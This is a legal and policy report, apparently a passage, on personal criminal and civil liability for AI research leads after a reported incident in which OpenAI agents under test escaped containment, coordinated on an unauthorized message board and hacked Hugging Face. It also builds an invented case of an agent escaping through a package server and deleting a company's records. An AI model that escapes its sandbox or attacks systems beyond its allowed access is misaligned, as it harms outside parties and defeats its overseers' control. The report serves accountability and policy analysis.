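If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Individuals can be imprisoned for violating it. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences, but that the answer under existing law may be unclear.

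The act is hard to apply to a careless AI test because its main offenses require intent. A person must intentionally access a computer without authorization, or knowingly send harmful code and intentionally cause damage. One offense requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. An AI research lead who starts a test intends the model to attack a practice target. If the model attacks a real company, the lead did not intend that access, however careless the test was. California's computer-crime law is similar, since its main offenses require a person to act knowingly.

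Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares an AI developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible. The comparison is a good argument for making a company pay damages, but it describes negligence or recklessness, and the hacking offenses require more. Tucker reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed the models to hack into other networks.

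Prosecutors can answer a defendant's claim of ignorance with the doctrine of willful blindness, which lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The doctrine might apply to a lead who read alarming test logs and then ordered the team to stop keeping them, but it would not apply to one who had never thought to check whether the test was properly sealed.

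Repeated incidents could make a case easier. A developer can call a model's first escape unforeseeable. That excuse is much weaker for a lead who runs the same test in the same environment after dozens of recorded escapes, just as a professor's excuse is weaker after a second inspection report on the same hazard. But knowing that a model might break in somewhere is still different from intending it to.

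Individuals face more legal risk if they lie about a breach afterwards. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony after he covered up a theft of user data. He received three years' probation. Nobody has accused OpenAI's staff of anything similar, and California says in its own complaint that the company told investigators about incidents it had not published.

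The FTC can also bind an executive without a criminal case. After a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC issued an order in 2023 that personally covered the company's chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he moves to a senior role at another company that collects data on many people, he must make sure it has a security program. Such an order is probably the most realistic way for an American regulator to hold an AI executive personally accountable under existing law, though the executive must have taken part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it.

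### Workplace safety law

Section 6425 would cover a research lead who supervises employees in California, but only if an employee is killed or suffers a lasting injury. Hugging Face's customers were not OpenAI's employees, and nobody was hurt. The section could apply if, for example, an AI system under test controlled laboratory equipment and caused a technician such an injury. Prosecutors would still have to find a safety standard the lead had violated, and California's workplace rules were not written for software that acts on its own.

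The federal offense is narrower. It applies only when an employer's willful violation causes an employee's death, and a first conviction carries at most six months in prison. In *United States v. Doig* (1991), a federal appeals court held that an employee could not be convicted of aiding his employer's violation. Harran's lawyers made a related argument, that rules addressed to employers did not bind a professor, which would have been much stronger under the federal law.

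If people outside the company died, prosecutors could consider involuntary manslaughter, as Baudendistel did in Harran's case. But they would have difficulty showing that the lead's conduct caused the deaths if a model had made many decisions in between.

### Responsible corporate officers

American law sometimes punishes executives for violations they neither intended nor knew about. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows this, comes from two Supreme Court cases on food and drugs.

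Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs, relabeled them and shipped them to doctors. The government prosecuted him and the company over adulterated and misbranded shipments. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. It held that he could be convicted under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without knowing that anything was wrong, as long as he had a "responsible share" in the transaction.

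*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same idea to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about it, and found them again when they returned. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. The court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. He had already received a similar warning about a warehouse in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that his subordinates were controlling the problem.

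Harran's defense would have been much weaker under this doctrine. He could not have relied on his assumption that Hurley had trained Sangji. Prosecutors would have needed to show only that he had the authority to correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he acted willfully.

An executive can still escape conviction under this doctrine by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. This defense might protect a research lead whose superiors had refused to pay for a secure test environment. Penalties are usually light, such as Park's $250 fine, and prison is rare. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, though one judge in the majority upheld them because he thought the producers had been negligent.

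The greatest limit of the *Park* doctrine for AI is that it requires an existing offense. The food and drug law makes certain shipments a crime regardless of intent, and the Clean Water Act expressly includes responsible corporate officers among the people it can punish. The AI statutes create no crimes, and the hacking law requires intent, which a prosecutor could not use *Park* to avoid proving. If a legislature made it a misdemeanor to test a dangerous model outside a sealed environment, the doctrine could plausibly reach a lead who had authority over the test.

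### The British model in finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a civil system for holding individuals responsible inside large organizations. It began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to blame any particular executive for a bank's failure. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. The firm must also file a statement of each manager's responsibilities and keep a map showing how responsibilities are divided among its managers.

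If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that area. It can fine or ban him if he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. The regulator has to prove this, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove their innocence. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate crime, but the regime's ordinary penalties are civil.

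A 2023 case involved work close to that of an AI company. TSB, a British bank, moved its customer records to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to check that the supplier was ready. He had not intended the failure, and the regulator did not have to argue about whether he was the responsible person.

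The AI statutes have nothing equivalent. Even in Illinois, where an auditor assesses the authority of senior staff, no regulator approves those staff or can penalize them for failing to use that authority.

### Proposals for personal liability

California once considered a criminal penalty. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so whoever signed a false certificate could have been charged. Wiener replaced this with civil penalties after the industry opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, and Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, contained no criminal penalty.

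In its AI law of September 2025, Italy's parliament told the government to draft one or more crimes for intentionally or negligently failing to take safety measures when producing AI systems or using them professionally, if the failure creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security. These crimes would be broader than section 6425 because they would cover negligence and would not require a death. But the instruction does not itself create an offense, and how far a researcher could be liable depends on what the government enacts.

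Some American legislators want less liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published its safety plan and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Cunningham later co-sponsored SB 315, so he evidently saw no conflict between requiring audits and limiting lawsuits.

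On 29 September 2026, AI company leaders Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang signed an accord at the White House. CBS News describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". The accord created no legal duty for the companies or for the people who signed it.

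## Whether the UCLA case is a model for AI research leads

The UCLA case is a poor model for prosecuting AI research leads under present law, but a fairly good guide to what a legislature would have to write to allow such prosecutions. Los Angeles prosecutors could charge Harran because they had specific written rules, a statute covering people who direct the work, a recorded warning, an identifiable victim, a traceable cause, and an outside investigator with subpoena power. AI research has some of these, but no statute that covers the people who direct it.

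Writers on AI liability have looked to other precedents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) compares the breach to the Morris Worm, a program that spread out of control across the internet in 1988. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) relies on the *Dotterweich* and *Park* cases about food and drug executives. Slabe worked on Australian laws under which company officers can go to prison for up to 25 years over a negligent workplace death, but he does not mention UCLA. The comparison below is this report's own.

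### What the UCLA charges depended on

| Element | At UCLA | In AI research, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific written rules | State rules on clothing, training and correcting hazards | Partial: companies mostly write their own |
| Statute covering those who direct the work | Section 6425 | Missing |
| Recorded warning | Wheatley's inspection report | Present, at least in some cases |
| Identifiable victim | An employee who died | Partial: companies and data owners, with no reported injuries |
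| Traceable cause | A short chain of events, partly disputed | Partial: good records of what agents did, weaker links to one person's decision |
| Outside investigator with subpoena power | Bureau of Investigations | Partial: attorneys general and the FTC, but no routine inquiry |

The clothing rule in the UCLA case was ten words long and required only that clothing be "appropriate", yet it supported a felony count. The state had written that rule, and it applied to every employer. The AI statutes instead require large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, so a company with a vague plan has fewer rules to break. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI left measurement methods, danger thresholds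 and the bodies that would assess companies largely undefined.

No AI statute makes it a crime for a research lead to direct unsafe work. According to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved. A research lead who ran an unsafe test would often be directly involved, but prosecutors would still need an offense that an individual can commit.

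AI companies may have better records of warnings than UCLA did. Florida's attorney general alleges in a civil suit that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled safety staff (LBC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*). OpenAI says it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards (FOX 13 News, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*).

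A general warning about a model is weaker evidence than Wheatley's report, which listed particular rooms. Some warnings may also be in logs that nobody has read. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators that agents act too fast and too often for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). An alert that only an AI system has received would not prove that a research lead knew about the problem.

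According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, a Shanghai court held the developers of a chatbot criminally liable for obscene conversations and treated their written instructions allowing explicit content as proof of intent. The case was under appeal when HaystackID described it. It is a poor guide to how a court would treat a failed safety test, because those developers had asked for the forbidden result.

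The victims of an AI breach may have reasons not to take legal action. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but said his company would not take legal action for the time being, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Sangji's family, by contrast, spent years pressing for a trial.

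A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. It claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. Prosecutors can act without a victim's cooperation, but they are more likely to act after a death. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT for guidance.

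Tracing the cause of an AI incident is in one respect easier than it was at UCLA. Sangji's syringe melted, and nobody knows exactly why the plunger came out. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research could establish that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But it is harder to connect an agent's behavior to one person's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Prosecutors could subpoena the documents, but would not learn from them why a model behaved as it did.

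Officials have subpoena power. California has used it against OpenAI, and Alabama did the same in August 2026 under its consumer protection laws. But Cal/OSHA's Bureau of Investigations examines worker deaths as part of its job, while no agency has to investigate every AI agent that escapes from a test.

Officials may never hear of an escape either. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting laws after the Hugging Face breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). By Slabe's summary, they think the new state statutes arguably did not require a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers had linked that attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me,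 It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

### An invented example

This example is invented, and its facts deliberately resemble the exchange between Wheatley and Harran in November 2008.

In a hypothetical case, a California AI company is testing how well a new model can hack. On 1 March its safety team warns the research lead in writing that agents in the test environment can reach the internet through a server that supplies software packages, and asks for a repair within 30 days. The lead replies that the group will move to new computers in May and asks to wait until then. The safety team agrees without setting a new date, and the tests continue. On 20 April an agent gets out through the package server, breaks into a shipping company's systems and deletes records. The shipping company loses $4 million, but nobody is physically injured.

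#### Under present law

A criminal case against the lead would probably fail because the main federal hacking offenses require intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the hacking law applies even to the company when an autonomous agent carried out the attack.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain" the crime would occur. American courts more often define recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, and the research lead in the example comes much closer to meeting that definition. Prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

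Schneier asks why OpenAI should not face charges, given that the Morris Worm was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote the worm, was guilty under the federal hacking law because he meant it to enter other people's computers, even though he did not mean it to do so much damage. The lead in the example never intended the agent to enter the shipping company's computers, so Morris's conviction would do little to help a prosecutor.

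The shipping company would have a strong civil case against the AI company. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and an injury caused by that failure, as Keith explained in *Panel* (2026), a report on a discussion in Washington. The warning of 1 March is very good evidence that the precautions were inadequate. The shipping company could probably sue the lead as well, but it would have little reason to, because the AI company has far more money. The two companies might also settle privately, in which case the lead might lose a job or a promotion, or might face no consequences.

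#### Under a statute modeled on section 6425

Suppose a legislature made it a crime for anyone who directs AI testing to willfully violate a containment standard, if the violation causes serious damage to an outside party. Suppose also that the standard prohibited running hacking tests in any environment with an open route to the internet.

Prosecutors would then have a better case than they had against Harran. They would need to show only that the lead knew the environment was open and ran the tests anyway, not that the lead wanted the agent to escape. The agent also escaped by the route described in the warning, so there would be little dispute about the cause. The case would be much weaker if the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw.

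The lead's best defense would be that the safety team agreed to the extension. The team cannot waive a state standard, but its agreement is evidence of what the lead believed. A jury might well acquit if the team had written that testing could continue. The defense would be weaker if the team had postponed only the repair, because the lead could have stopped the tests in the meantime, just as Harran's group could have worn lab coats before it moved upstairs.

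The safety team could also be liable. UCLA's safety staff probably fell outside section 6425 because they had so little authority. But a safety team that can stop a test might be said to control it, and this team agreed to wait. A legislature that copied section 6425 word for word could therefore give safety staff a reason to refuse authority. To avoid that, it would need to exempt them or limit their liability to cases such as deliberate concealment.

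It would also need to write the containment standard to bind the person who directs the test as well as the company, which would settle the question Harran's petition left open.

A lesser offense modeled on section 6423 would be easier to prove because it would require only negligence. Section 6423 also covers repeated violations that create "a real and apparent hazard" to employees, according to the text published by Public.Law. If "employees" were changed to "outside parties", that provision could apply to a lead who kept running tests after the warning.

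Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would address some of the same issues. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they "knew, or had reason to know," that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The company in the example had reason to know, because it was testing the model's ability to hack. Murphy said the bill would make "the heads of big AI companies" develop responsibly or face prison. The bill's definition of a developer would determine whether it also covers a research lead several levels below them.

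### The argument for personal liability

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, argues that AI companies and their managers should face large fines, prosecution and jail if they fail to control their models. He compares AI chief executives to drunk drivers, a comparison Naveen Sangji also made about Harran. The argument applies to research leads only if they control the work and can recognize a dangerous test. It also assumes that fines on companies are too small to matter and that leads would listen to safety staff if they could be punished personally.

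#### Whether leads control the work

A research lead usually decides which model to test, what to ask it to do and when to start the test, and is often best placed to stop it. The main objection is that many people contribute to any AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the "many hands problem", and Dickinson Wright lists the developer, the vendor, the business using the agent and the employee who started it.

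This objection is much stronger for a product on sale than for an internal test, which has no customers. But even for an internal test, one team may have built the environment and another approved it, while an executive set the deadline. Harran had more control than many AI research leads do, because he hired his staff, chose the chemistry and ran his own laboratory.

A broad statute could therefore make scapegoats of middle managers. If an executive refuses to delay a launch, the lead must choose between running an unsafe test and missing the deadline, and prosecutors might find it easier to charge the lead than the executive. Canadian law addresses part of this problem by making a company's liability depend on whether its senior officers were at fault, so the company cannot escape liability by delegating duties to lower managers (CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic). Florida's civil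 suit likewise names Altman personally. Under a fair criminal statute, a lead could avoid conviction by showing that superiors had refused the money or time for a repair, and prosecutors could charge those superiors instead.

#### Whether leads can recognize a dangerous test

Sigma-Aldrich had published instructions for handling tert-butyllithium, whereas the rules for containing AI agents are newer and far less settled. A Just Security article argues that generative AI's unpredictability may protect developers from liability where the law requires proof that they acted knowingly or willfully.

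A lead may receive dozens of warnings in a month, and after a breach, hindsight will make the one that came true seem far more important than it did at the time. Participants in the discussion Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful.

Other lawyers think developers should not be able to use surprise as a defense. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability just because an agent caused harm in a new or obscure way. Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Both arguments are convincing for civil claims but much less so for a willful felony, where prosecutors have to show what the lead actually knew, not what a careful person would have foreseen.

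Even a serious accident does not prove that someone deserves blame. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* describes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which a robot injures a child despite extensive precautions. The developer may not have been negligent even if the injury was foreseeable. The commission believes a gap in liability does not by itself justify a new law. A felony for research leads would be easiest to defend if it applied only after a warning as specific as the one in the invented example.

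#### Whether fines are too small

The maximum fines in the state AI laws are very small for a large developer, but a legislature can raise them or make companies pay for more of the damage. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, favors changing the law to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. According to Slabe, Weil would make frontier developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, as the law does with keepers of wild animals. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill with the same kind of strict liability for catastrophes.

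Fining the lead instead might have little effect, because employers often cover such costs, as the University of California covered Harran's legal fees. California law generally requires employers to cover the necessary costs of their employees' work. It also requires them to cover employees' losses caused by the employer's own "want of ordinary care", according to Justia's *2007 California Labor Code Article 2. Obligations Of Employer* (2007). An AI company would also want its research lead to have a good lawyer, since the lead's testimony could hurt the company.

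The real threats in personal liability are prison and a criminal record, which a company cannot take on for its research lead. Harran received neither, after almost seven years of charges. The small size of today's fines is therefore a much better reason to increase company penalties than to prosecute researchers.

#### Whether safety staff would gain

The best argument for personal liability is that it gives research leads a reason to act on safety warnings. In the invented example, the safety team's memo would be the main evidence against the lead, so a lead who understood this would probably stop the tests or insist on a quick repair, without the safety team having to threaten anyone. However, there is little direct evidence, even from UCLA, that liability has this effect.

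The most serious objection is that leads might avoid creating or finding evidence. They could ask for warnings by telephone, or discourage staff from looking through old test records. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing past tests, and its staff might have been less willing to look if the results could have sent a colleague to prison. Painter urged companies and the government to disclose more about incidents and safeguards.

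A legislature could reduce this risk by giving lighter penalties to leads who promptly report a breach and heavier ones to those who destroy records. Some risk would remain, because a lead can avoid asking a question without destroying any records.

### Other ways to make someone answerable

#### Named responsible persons

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to named managers, which is designed to prevent the kind of confusion UCLA had about who should correct safety problems. These managers also answer for the AI used in their part of the business, according to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026).

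A committee of the British Parliament has asked the financial regulator to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Curvestone, a software vendor, says that none of the firms consulted in a review of the rules for senior managers wanted a different system of accountability. Both sources are about financial firms that use AI, and few of those firms will be testing a model that can escape containment.

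An AI company could name the person who has authority to stop each kind of dangerous test. This would take little effort and would make it harder to blame a junior manager if a test went wrong. It would have little effect unless a regulator could penalize that person for failing to act.

#### Signed statements

A rule could also require a research lead to sign a statement before each high-risk test, confirming that someone had checked the environment and listing any uncorrected warnings. In the example, the lead would have had to disclose the open package server, stop the test or sign a false statement. A false statement is usually easier to prove than a willful safety violation.

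The form would have to be specific. Harran had signed for a safety handbook that he did not remember seeing. A general promise to follow the safety rules would probably achieve as little at an AI company.

#### Company duties and outside monitoring

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let a federal official license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could restrict development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating frontier AI companies as organizations, instead of writing rules for particular models or uses. This approach would suit internal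 tests, since a model can do damage before anyone releases it or decides how to use it.

Slabe proposes a new crime for companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. In the invented example, the company would have to explain why its safety team left a known hole open, and it would probably be convicted if $4 million was above the threshold.

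Some proposals rely more on incentives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers certified by government-authorized private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would not cover a company whose model escaped during the company's own test, so the developer in the example would still have to pay. The discussion in Washington also included compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents.

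UCLA's experience supports giving companies safety duties under outside monitoring more than prosecuting research leads, because much of the safety improvement at UCLA came before the charges. But UCLA acted only after a death and under pressure from a regulator with legal powers. The White House accord of September 2026 provides no such pressure, and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being "morally bound" by it.

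#### Protected reporting

The engineers running the tests in the invented example would have known that nobody had closed the route to the internet. California's Labor Code already protects employees from punishment for good-faith complaints about workplace safety (section reproduced in California Department of Pesticide Regulation, 2024). That protection was written for dangers to workers, while SB 53 mainly protects reports of catastrophic risk. A warning that a test might cost a shipping company $4 million could fall outside both, although the state's general whistleblower law may cover it if the test breaks another law.

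A legislature could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports a poorly isolated test, however large or small the likely damage. The engineer would need to be able to report to someone outside the lead's chain of command who had the power to stop the test.
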